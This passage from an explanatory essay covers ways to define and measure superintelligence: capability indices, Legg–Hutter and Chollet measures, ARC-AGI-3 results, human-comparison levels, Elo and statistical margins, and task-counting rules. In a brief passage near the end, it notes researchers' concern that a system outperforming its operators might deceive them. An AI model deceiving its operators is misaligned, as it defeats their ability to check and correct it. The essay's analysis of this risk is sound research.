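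The first row shows superhuman scores in science, but the researchers warn that the benchmarks mainly reward recall across a whole field. On one chemistry benchmark, the best model answered 81% of the questions correctly and chemists with doctorates only 43%, which doesn't make the model a better chemist. The human results are also sparse, especially for long tasks. In four of the ten runs of the researchers' calculation, the best models still scored below the average adult on puzzles. The researchers forecast that models would reach expert level on puzzles in spring 2027. That may already be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra came out shortly after the forecast with its near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3.

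Anyone who defines superintelligence as "above the human level" on four scales instead of one has to decide whether a system must exceed that level on all four, and whether four scales are enough to cover virtually every field.

### Choosing a cut-off

If a legislature defined superintelligence as a score above 200 on the index, without a comparison with people, it would have no basis in the index for choosing 200 over 190 or 250. Ho and colleagues suggest expressing progress in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say what a system two such jumps ahead could do.

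The number has to come from tasks. Suppose experts agree that a certain benchmark contains work only a superintelligence could do, and that a system should get 90% on it. If the benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope *α*, the formula gives the cut-off:

$$C = D + \frac{\ln(0.9/0.1)}{\alpha} \approx D + \frac{2.2}{\alpha}$$

If the benchmark were GDPx and the model scoring 12% on it had an index score of 169, the cut-off would be about 189 with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and about 221 with WeirdML's slope of 0.08. A few low scores aren't enough to determine which slope is right, so the cut-off would be uncertain by about 30 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2.

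Changing scores would also complicate a fixed cut-off. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 at its release to 169 in November. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when it adds results, so a model's score can change without new tests of that model. Other indices may also give different results. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, while Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, had the two tied at 53 on its index in September. Anthropic also has an internal version of Epoch AI's index, built mostly on private benchmarks. The internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organization.

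A law could deal with this by naming the index, the version and the date. Experts would still have to agree on a benchmark that only a superintelligence could pass. They could then give that benchmark to any system directly, and would need the index only for systems that had not taken it.

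## Scores of intelligence that use no human norm

The Epoch Capabilities Index ranks AI models without a human norm group, but its scores still depend on which benchmarks people have written. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided that choice by including every task a computer could set. They wanted one score for any agent, from a fly to a superintelligence. They rejected IQ because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because the population of machines keeps changing, so an unchanged machine would fall in rank as newer ones appeared.

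### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter condensed existing definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it, and an environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a maze or a game. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent learns its goal from the rewards, as a dog learns from treats which trick its owner wants, so it doesn't need to understand language.

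The score of an agent *π* is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Upsilon(\pi)$ | The universal intelligence of agent *π* |
| $\mu$ | One environment |
| $E$ | All environments that a computer could simulate and that pay out a total reward of at most 1 |
| $V_\mu^\pi$ | The total reward that *π* can expect to collect in *μ* |
| $K(\mu)$ | The complexity of *μ*: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
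| $2^{-K(\mu)}$ | The weight of *μ*, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The correct answer for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

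Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it switches between them. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb up for no reward and earn a much larger one on the way down. The third is chess. One agent is a program that can only play chess, and the other is a simple learner that tries actions and remembers which ones earned rewards. The complexity values in this example are made up, and real ones would be much larger.

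| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.001** | **0.325** |

The learner scores over 300 times as much as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because the table is of some use almost everywhere.

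### One scale from AGI to AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted average.

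Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, apply the score to superintelligence in a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*. They place AGI, ASI and AIXI on a single continuum, with AGI roughly level with a median person, ASI far above that, and AIXI at the upper limit. They don't set a minimum score for ASI. They describe it informally as a system that outperforms large groups of experts, and argue that a precise cut-off is unnecessary as long as ASI scores much higher than AGI.

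This continuum has an upper end, which the IQ scale lacks, but nobody has measured where people or current AI systems lie on it. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a human would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. Some learning algorithms might do better across all computable environments. If so, a machine could score above humans on this scale and still be unable to hold a conversation.

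It is also unclear whether to score a trained model or the method that produced it. AIXI is a learning method that starts with no data, while a language model has already been trained. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the right comparison is either between AIXI and the model's design and training method, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised model might even beat AIXI on a narrow set of benchmarks, though AIXI would eventually score higher as the set grew broader.

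### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can work out the complexity of every environment, so we can't know all the weights, which depend on complexity. We might find a 500-bit program that describes an environment, but we can't always rule out a shorter one, because some shorter programs may run forever and we can't always tell which.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that any program could exploit, even though nobody can check for every possible pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could have built a regular sequence that passed them all. A practical test of intelligence could generate random programs, use them as environments, and weight an agent's results by the length of each program. Legg and Veness worked on building such a test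 in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

An earlier test, the C-Test, used a version of complexity that also counts running time, which makes it computable. It asks people or machines to continue series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. The designers can calculate how complex a question is without finding anyone who can solve it, so they could write questions beyond the human range. This avoids one problem with extending the IQ scale. But a special-purpose program might solve letter series and nothing else. Legg and Hutter also object that the test taker only watches a pattern and never has to act.

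### Why the score depends on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose we choose a machine with a built-in command for chess. Chess might then take 2 bits to describe, while the buttons take 9 and the slide takes 10. The chess program now scores 0.25 and the learner about 0.0025, which reverses their order although neither agent has changed.

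Legg and Hutter (2007) accepted that this could happen, but expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the score is "entirely subjective" unless the choice of machine is restricted. They proved that for any program, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives a score as close to the maximum as we like.

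Their proofs use environments that punish any departure from a chosen behaviour. In a simple case, an agent that does nothing on its first turn gets the maximum reward for ever, and any other agent gets nothing. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, an agent that never acts scores above 0.999. An AIXI designed for an ordinary machine scores below 0.001 if it does anything on its first turn. Every other environment keeps a thousandth of its former weight, which is equivalent to adding only about ten bits to its description.

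Leike and Hutter found no accepted rule for deciding which machines are natural, so we have no agreed basis for excluding such a machine, even if nobody would choose it. Markus Müller had tried to rank machines by how easily they could simulate one another, and proved that the method gives no stable answer. We could require that a machine be easy to simulate on some standard computer, but we would then have to choose that computer.

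The choice of reference machine matters less for a rough ranking than for a cut-off. We can rule out machines with a built-in command for chess or a reward for doing nothing, and a very capable agent would probably still outscore a very weak one on the machines that remain. But even a reasonable change of machine could move a system across a cut-off.

### Whether the score counts the tasks people care about

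An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another has about 10³⁰ times less weight. Describing a hospital takes a very long program, so running hospitals better than anyone alive would add almost nothing to a machine's score. Even a billion tasks of that complexity would add very little.

The best defence is that a high score requires an agent to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Such an agent is a powerful general learner and could presumably learn to run a hospital. This defence assumes that simple environments are a good guide to the ones we live in. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

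Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". They warn that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they also suggest a softer version that gives more weight to tasks that interest people. One way to do this is to choose a different reference machine, on which a task like running a hospital has a short description and so more weight. This would use the same freedom of choice that makes the score subjective in Leike and Hutter's proofs. But someone would have to decide which tasks interest people, including people in the future, so the score would no longer come from theory alone.

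### Chollet's efficiency in acquiring skills

Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on the rewards an agent earns, so a machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would score as well as one that worked the answers out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is no evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce it with training data or built-in knowledge.

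His example is OpenAI Five, a system that trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. A person who plays at that level must have learned from far less practice, so we can expect them to learn other things quickly too, but we can't expect this of a system that needed 45,000 years.

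Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified notation, a system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

For each task *T*, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as success and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on reaching it. *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. *P* measures how much of the solution was built into the system, and *E* measures how much relevant information it received during training. *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, measures how far the solution goes beyond what was needed in training.

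Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, and both start with built-in knowledge of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.1, so its fraction is 0.8/(0.1 + 0.1), or 4. The other has to see the same information many times and needs experience of 0.7, so its fraction is 0.8/(0.1 + 0.7), or 1. On this task, the first system is four times as intelligent as the second by Chollet's measure.

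Chollet's formula has no norm group, but like Legg and Hutter's it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general. It also requires people to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet considers this unavoidable. He thinks the mind handles only a limited range of tasks, just as the body can run, swim and climb but couldn't survive on most planets. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and argues that we should measure machines on the range of tasks that matter to humans.

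### What Chollet's objection means for task thresholds

Chollet's argument also applies to definitions of superintelligence that only require a machine to outperform people. If a law listed 1,000 tasks, a company could train a system heavily on each of them. The system might then beat every expert at the listed tasks and still fail at a task that wasn't listed.

This is a good reason not to use a fixed, published list. It is a weaker objection to thresholds that include unfamiliar tasks, since developers can't train a system on answers that nobody has. A machine that solves open problems in mathematics hasn't memorised the solutions, although it may have needed vast amounts of data to become good at mathematics.

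Chollet also accepts that performance is the right measure when we only want the task done. A hospital that needs accurate diagnoses has no reason to care how many scans the system trained on, and a cyberattack is no less dangerous because the system behind it learned slowly. The amount of training matters when we want to predict how a system will handle something new.

### The ARC-AGI tests in late 2026

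Chollet built a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, to measure this kind of learning. The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need only knowledge he considers innate in people, such as what an object is and how to count small numbers. A harder version followed when AI systems improved, and Aguilera Briones reports a best result of 24% in its 2025 competition.

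ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, uses small games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The test also compares the number of actions they need with a human baseline, which makes it closer to Chollet's definition than a test that only counts correct answers. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

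The test didn't stay hard for long. By July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho had scored 100% on the public games, with help from software that tested its theories about each game. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% on games that aren't public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%.

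In one nearly perfect run, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could win. The human figures come from tests of about 500 members of the public.

By this measure, Astra learns such games more efficiently than a typical person. Yet ARC Prize does not call it an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world. Aguilera Briones had already warned that Chollet's definition might end up measuring skill at one class of puzzle. Astra's work on Epoch AI's office tasks fell short of the standard for human staff, which supports that concern.

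The action count also covers only part of Chollet's formula. It measures how much experience the model needed within a game, but leaves out any relevant knowledge the model gained in training. Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. If Astra's training included many similar games, its efficiency by his formula would be lower than the action count suggests.

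### Whether either score could define superintelligence

Someone could define a superintelligence as any agent with a Legg-Hutter score above some number *c*. But they would have no way to choose *c*, because nobody knows what a human scores, and no way to check whether a machine had reached it. Even for ranking agents, the score has been most useful when the agents are very simple. Legg and Hutter showed that an agent that looks two steps ahead scores higher than one that looks only one ahead, but they note that such comparisons are usually difficult for more complex agents.

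Chollet's idea leads to a threshold that we could test, at least approximately. We might call a system superintelligent if it can learn any new skill with a tenth of the practice that the quickest human learners need. The tasks would have to be long, because no player, however intelligent, can win a short game in fewer moves than its shortest solution.

Superintelligence in the usual sense is about what a system can already do, which Drexler distinguished from the ability to learn. Chollet's measure scores how efficiently a system learns, so a definition based on it would define something else. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning. Chollet's measure would rank a quick learner that knows almost nothing above a machine that outperforms every expert after vast amounts of training,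 though the quick learner would be the better choice for a job that nobody has done before.

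## Thresholds set by comparison with human performance

We need no common unit of intelligence to compare a system with people, because we only have to rank them within each task. If a system writes better contracts than the best lawyer, better proofs than the best mathematician and better songs than the best songwriter, we can say that it beats people at all three without deciding whether a contract takes more intelligence than a song.

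The main advantage of defining superintelligence by comparison with people is that it requires only a ranking. Michell's doubt about whether intelligence is a quantity therefore doesn't affect the definition, and neither does the choice of scoring scale. If a system finishes a job in 10 minutes and the fastest person takes 40, the system ranks higher whether we record minutes, jobs per day or the logarithm of either.

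Ranking a system against people doesn't show how far it exceeds them, so a ranking can't express the "greatly" in Bostrom's 2014 definition. The ranking is also only as good as the measurements of human performance. If a system outperforms people on some tasks but not others, the threshold must also specify how many tasks it has to win.

### The levels of Morris and colleagues

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI", sorted AI systems by how their performance compares with that of people:

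| Level | Performance | Example that does one kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not compared with people | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
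| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold |

A general system is rated at a given level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, and a general system at level 5 is an ASI. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, does that one task better than the top scientists, so it is superhuman but not an ASI.

The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, for example, these are people who are literate and fluent in English. The choice of comparison group can move a system by more than one level. OpenAI's GPT-4 was originally reported to have scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. One Useful Thing, a newsletter about AI, describes a later analysis that put it at the 69th percentile of everyone who took the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed. The drop from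 69 to 48 comes entirely from the change of comparison group. If skilled adults are those who passed, GPT-4 was just short of Competent on this exam, although the original figure would have made it Expert.

Level 5 avoids this problem because a system that beats everyone also beats every subgroup. But Morris and colleagues did not specify by how much a system must beat people to reach Level 5, and they left the choice of tasks to others. Google researchers returned to the question of tasks in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

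### From the best person to a whole research field

A system could beat every individual and still do worse than a large organization. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, therefore kept the top level of the 2023 scale but replaced the individual experts with groups. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks available in 2010. An ASI should reliably outperform such a group on virtually all tasks and be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

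The group of 20,000 experts has a total of 200,000 years of working time, while the system has at most one calendar year. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a similar threshold, above what large groups of top experts could do together.

A group doesn't always set a higher threshold than an individual. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed several groups of people on the scale that Ho and colleagues built for AI models, using only technical and scientific benchmarks. Experts scored 2.54, committees of experts 2.97, and top performers 4.53. On such questions, adding a few more experts helps much less than choosing a top performer. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by comparing AI with either the best individual or a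 group of the ideal size, whichever performs better.

Nobody will ever run this contest as described, so the closest substitute is to compare AI with what human researchers have achieved. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. When AI solves a problem that a field has worked on for decades without success, it outperforms that field's record. But no field has ever worked as a coordinated, full-time team of 20,000 people, so we can only guess what such a team would have found.

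Another possible test is whether a system can repeat the discoveries made in a field between 2010 and 2020. The system would have to be trained only on material written before 2010, because otherwise it might reproduce the answers from its training data.

### Why the human standard needs a date

People can do more as their tools improve, so the threshold "better than people" rises as well. In the extreme case Genewein and colleagues describe, people may use any technology they can invent, so they can match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and giving it the task. Limiting people to ten years and the technology of 2010 keeps the comparison meaningful, because they could not build an ASI under those limits.

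Other definitions also fix the date of the human performance they use for comparison. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI partly by whether a system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile "based on 2025 performance". If the definition had no date, an unchanged system could stop qualifying as AGI because better tools had raised professionals' performance.

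For some purposes, an AI system should be compared with people who use current tools, even though that standard changes as the tools improve. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Someone who wants to know whether it is safe enough should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the kind of driver it would replace. An employer choosing between an AI system and an accountant should likewise assume that the accountant has a computer.

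A fixed date also produces odd results as time passes. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI helped translate the Bun project, about 500,000 lines of code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. Zig didn't exist in 2010, so it is unclear what the imagined experts would be asked to do. Either such tasks don't count, or the experts must receive the language manuals, which weakens the 2010 cutoff.

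Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that avoids dates, under which a system counts as an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. A pocket calculator meets this standard for multiplication, since mathematicians can't make its answers more accurate. For general intelligence, the standard could be very high, because people might still be able to improve an AI's results long after it had surpassed them.

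They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could not improve a system's thinking, they would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. The definition also seems harder to check than the one they kept, because a failed collaboration might only mean that the people hadn't yet learned how to help.

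### The gap between the best and the median professional

Most definitions of superintelligence require a large lead over humans but don't say how large. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, does specify the size. It defines ASI as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

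The definition also specifies conditions that the older ones leave open. The system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and it must reach this level in 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the project kept ASI as a separate milestone and used "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system would come very close to meeting Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence, which requires no minimum lead.

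To say that one gap is twice another, we need a scale. For its milestone for AI researchers, the project imagines drawing endless new people from the process that produced the profession, as if from parallel Earths. It then finds what share of them the AI would outperform and uses the bell curve to convert this share into standard deviations above the median. It refers to the same method for ASI. If *s* is the result, the condition is

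$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

Suppose the best person at some job is one in a million. This puts them 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so an ASI has to be three times as far above it, or about 14.3 standard deviations. Only one person in about $5 \times 10^{45}$ would be that good, which corresponds to an IQ of 314. The definition starts from performance at actual jobs, but its margin is again a rank in a hypothetical population.

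The project uses the median performance that would result if everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, had trained for the job. If it used the median of actual professionals, the margin would depend on how selective the profession is. In a field with only fifty brilliant practitioners, that median might be close to the best, and an ASI would need only a small lead.

A scale based on performance gives a more concrete answer and doesn't rely on hypothetical people. On the scale where experts score 2.54 and top performers score 4.53, the gap is 1.99. An ASI would need to score twice that gap above top performers, or about 8.5 (4.53 + 2 × 1.99). GPT-5 scored 2.81, which was about 1.05 higher than GPT-4 by Ho and colleagues' estimates, so the target is more than five such increases above GPT-5. This is only a rough guide, because the scale leaves out the benchmarks that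 people find easy.

The definition doesn't say what an ASI could do, but basing its required lead on the gap between the best and median human performers is reasonable because the lead then adapts to the task. In mathematics, the best may be far above the median, so an ASI would need an enormous lead. The required lead would be small in proofreading, where a good professional already catches nearly every error.

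### Elo ratings

Chess has a better-tested unit for a lead. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when they do worse. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the share of the points they should win is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. With a lead of 400, *E* is 1/(1 + 1/10), or 0.91. With a lead of 800, it is 1/(1 + 1/100), or 0.99. The stronger player should therefore take about 91 points from 100 games in the first case and 99 in the second. This is the same logistic curve as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question.

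The Elo formula can also convert a match score into a rating difference. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, which implies a lead of only 58 rating points. Six games are too few to be sure of even that. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue at level 4, not level 5, although it had beaten the best human player.

Elo ratings could make the AI Futures Project's margin easy to test in chess. If the median professional is rated 2,500 and the champion 2,850, the gap is 350 points, and an ASI needs a rating of 2,850 + 2 × 350, or 3,550. At that rating, it should score about 98% of the points against the champion. The method also works for any task where judges can pick the better of two pieces of work, such as legal briefs.

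A rating applies only to the contest it comes from. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful adult, so greater intelligence can't produce a lead there. Requiring a 400-point lead at every task would therefore exclude all possible systems, unless the list left out tasks that people already do perfectly. A 400-point lead in chess also doesn't mean the same as one in writing briefs, where luck and taste matter more.

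Bostrom objects that knowing an AI had an IQ of 6,455 would give us no idea what it could actually do. The same objection applies to a chess rating of 6,455. We would know that the system wins at chess, but not whether it could explain the game to a child.

Large leads are hard to measure. If a system wins 100 games out of 100, we can be 95% confident only that it would win at least 97% in the long run, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. The true lead could be much larger, because a perfect score sets no upper limit on it.

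### A margin that grows with the number of tasks

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposed a statistical margin. The scale borrows its form from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilizations by the energy they use, and its top level is superintelligence. A battery of tasks is divided into families, and within each family the system competes with teams of experts or the best existing automated systems, under the same limits on cost. If *d* is the system's average lead over *n* tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of its lead from task to task, the margin is

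$$m = \frac{d}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{d}{s}\sqrt{n}$$

Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2 for the margin, which is the average lead, $d$, divided by its standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$. The standard error measures how uncertain the average lead is. It shrinks as the number of tasks, $n$, grows, so the margin rises even if the lead stays the same. Any positive lead, however small, therefore passes once $n$ reaches $(2s/d)^2$.

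Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and the system's lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points:

| Average lead | Tasks needed to reach a margin of 2 |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 |
| 5 points | 64 |
| 1 point | 1,600 |
| 0.5 points | 6,400 |
| 0.1 points | 160,000 |

With this margin, a system whose work is half a point better than the experts' fails when tested on 64 tasks but passes when tested on 6,400. The margin is useful for checking whether the lead is real, but it doesn't show whether the lead is large. The word "significantly" in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has the same problem.

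A half-point lead over experts would not be enough by itself to reach Chojecki's top level, which also requires low cost and continued self-improvement, among other things. But none of the other requirements is for a larger lead.

The repair is simple. Whoever sets the threshold should state a minimum lead, $d_0$, and require that

$$\frac{d - d_0}{s/\sqrt{n}} \geq 2$$

If $d_0$ is 10 points and the standard error across 400 tasks is 1 point, the system needs an average lead of 12 points. More tasks would bring the required lead closer to 10 points but never below it.

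Requiring a system to beat experts by a fixed margin can fail on a capped scale. If experts already score 97 out of 100, no system can lead them by 10 points. Comparing error rates makes more sense for such tasks. If experts make 30 mistakes per thousand decisions and a system makes three, the system leads by only 2.7 percentage points, but its error rate is a tenth of theirs.

### What a sound human baseline needs

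All these margins depend on proper measurements of human performance, which the *HumanVQA* audit showed are often missing. Even where a human baseline exists, the result can depend on how researchers count.

In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams of people attempted a set of very hard mathematics problems. Together they scored about 35%, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. The average team score was lower, partly because not every team had all the knowledge it needed. Epoch AI estimated that a fair figure was between 20% and 30%. A model that scored 32% would therefore be above or below the human level, depending on which figure is used.

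The more generous rule gives people eight attempts, while the model in the comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini, had one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. A fair test would give both sides the same number of attempts.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* says developers who compare a model with people should state what resources the people could use, and should give a reason if they summarize the people's results differently from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

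The sample must also be large enough for the claim. Suppose a system beats everyone in a random sample of *n* skilled adults. We can then be 95% confident that no more than a share $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ of all skilled adults would beat it:

| People tested, all of whom lose | Share of skilled adults who might still win |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

Showing in this way that a system has reached level 3 on one task therefore takes about 29 people, and level 4 takes about 299. A random sample isn't enough for level 5, because it almost certainly won't include the best person in the world. Researchers have to find the best people through competitions, prizes or professional reputation, and give them a reason to try hard. Finding them is easy in chess, which has a world ranking, but harder in fields that don't, such as tax advice.

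A machine's performance also depends on the conditions under which it is used. Morris and colleagues judged that the image generator DALL-E 2 could perform at Expert level but often performed only at Competent level, because most users didn't know how to write good instructions for it. They recommend rating a system by what it can demonstrably do, whether or not it has been put to use. This is sensible for superintelligence, since a dangerous ability doesn't have to be in everyday use to matter, but it requires testers who are skilled at getting the best performance from the system.

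### Whether people are the right yardstick

If the aim is to describe intelligence in general, it is fair to object that human ability is an arbitrary point on the scale of possible intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score, for example, is defined without reference to human ability.

Most people who ask whether a system is superintelligent want to know whether it could replace the best experts, or whether anyone could still check or stop it. Both answers depend on how the system compares with people. Morris and colleagues expect many of the most extreme risks to emerge at their top two levels, because a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might be able to deceive them.

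This argument also limits which people should be in the comparison. To deceive its operators, a system needs to outperform them, not every human. A safety rule might therefore need a lower threshold than a definition of superintelligence.

A harder problem arises when no person can judge the work, though some work can be checked without human judgment. Genewein and colleagues point to hundreds of mathematical papers that AI produced in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Weather forecasts, chess games and predictions of a protein's shape can also be scored without relying on anyone's opinion.

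For these tasks, people don't need to take part in every comparison. If an old system leads the best person by 400 Elo points and a new system leads the old one by another 400, the new system's lead over the person should be 800. The two systems can play each other as many times as needed, but the 800-point estimate is only as reliable as the Elo formula.

When performance can be judged only by opinion, the judges' ability limits what a comparison can measure. If experts can pick the better of two plans to reduce a city's traffic only 60% of the time, an adviser whose plans are always better will still win only 60% of the comparisons, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 70 points. A superintelligent adviser and an excellent one would therefore get similar ratings. The experts may also prefer whichever plan is more persuasive. The city could try the plans and measure the traffic, but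 that would take years and would be unacceptable for a plan that could do irreversible harm.

Some abilities have no human baseline because no person has them. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and they count any such ability as superhuman by definition. Taken literally, this rule makes a radio superhuman, since no person can detect radio waves. The rule needs the same restriction as the rest of the definition, that the task must matter to someone. For translating whale calls, the useful threshold is a stated standard, such as predicting how the whales will respond, because being "better than any human" would require almost no ability.

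## How many tasks a superintelligence must win

Bostrom's 2014 definition allows a superintelligence to lose at some things, since it has to exceed people only in "virtually all domains of interest". Anyone applying the definition has to list the domains and decide how many the system may lose, and either choice can change whether the system qualifies.

### A worked example with ten families of tasks

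In this invented example, testers give a system and the best human performers the same tasks from ten families and score their work out of 100.

| Family | Best people | System | System's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 98 | 18 |
| Programming | 85 | 93 | 8 |
| Scientific research | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Medical diagnosis | 88 | 93 | 5 |
| Law | 86 | 90 | 4 |
| Writing | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Business planning | 82 | 85 | 3 |
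| Teaching | 88 | 91 | 3 |
| Negotiation | 84 | 89 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 95 | 30 | −65 |
| **Average** | **85.8** | **84.5** | **−1.3** |

If any lead counts as a win, the system wins nine families out of ten. It passes a rule that requires a simple majority or nine wins in ten, but fails one that requires a win in every family. It also fails if we compare averages, because it trails by 65 points on handling objects and leads by a combined 52 points on the other nine families.

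Now suppose the testers divide one family into smaller ones, without changing anyone's performance. They might split mathematics into algebra, geometry, number theory and statistics, or split handling objects into laundry, dishes and cooking. If each part has the same scores as the original family, the verdicts are:

| Rule | Original ten | Mathematics split into four | Handling objects split into three |
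|---|---|---|---|
| All families | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Nine in ten | Passes (9 of 10) | Passes (12 of 13) | Fails (9 of 12) |
| Most | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Higher average | Fails (84.5 to 85.8) | Passes (87.6 to 84.5) | Fails (75.4 to 87.3) |

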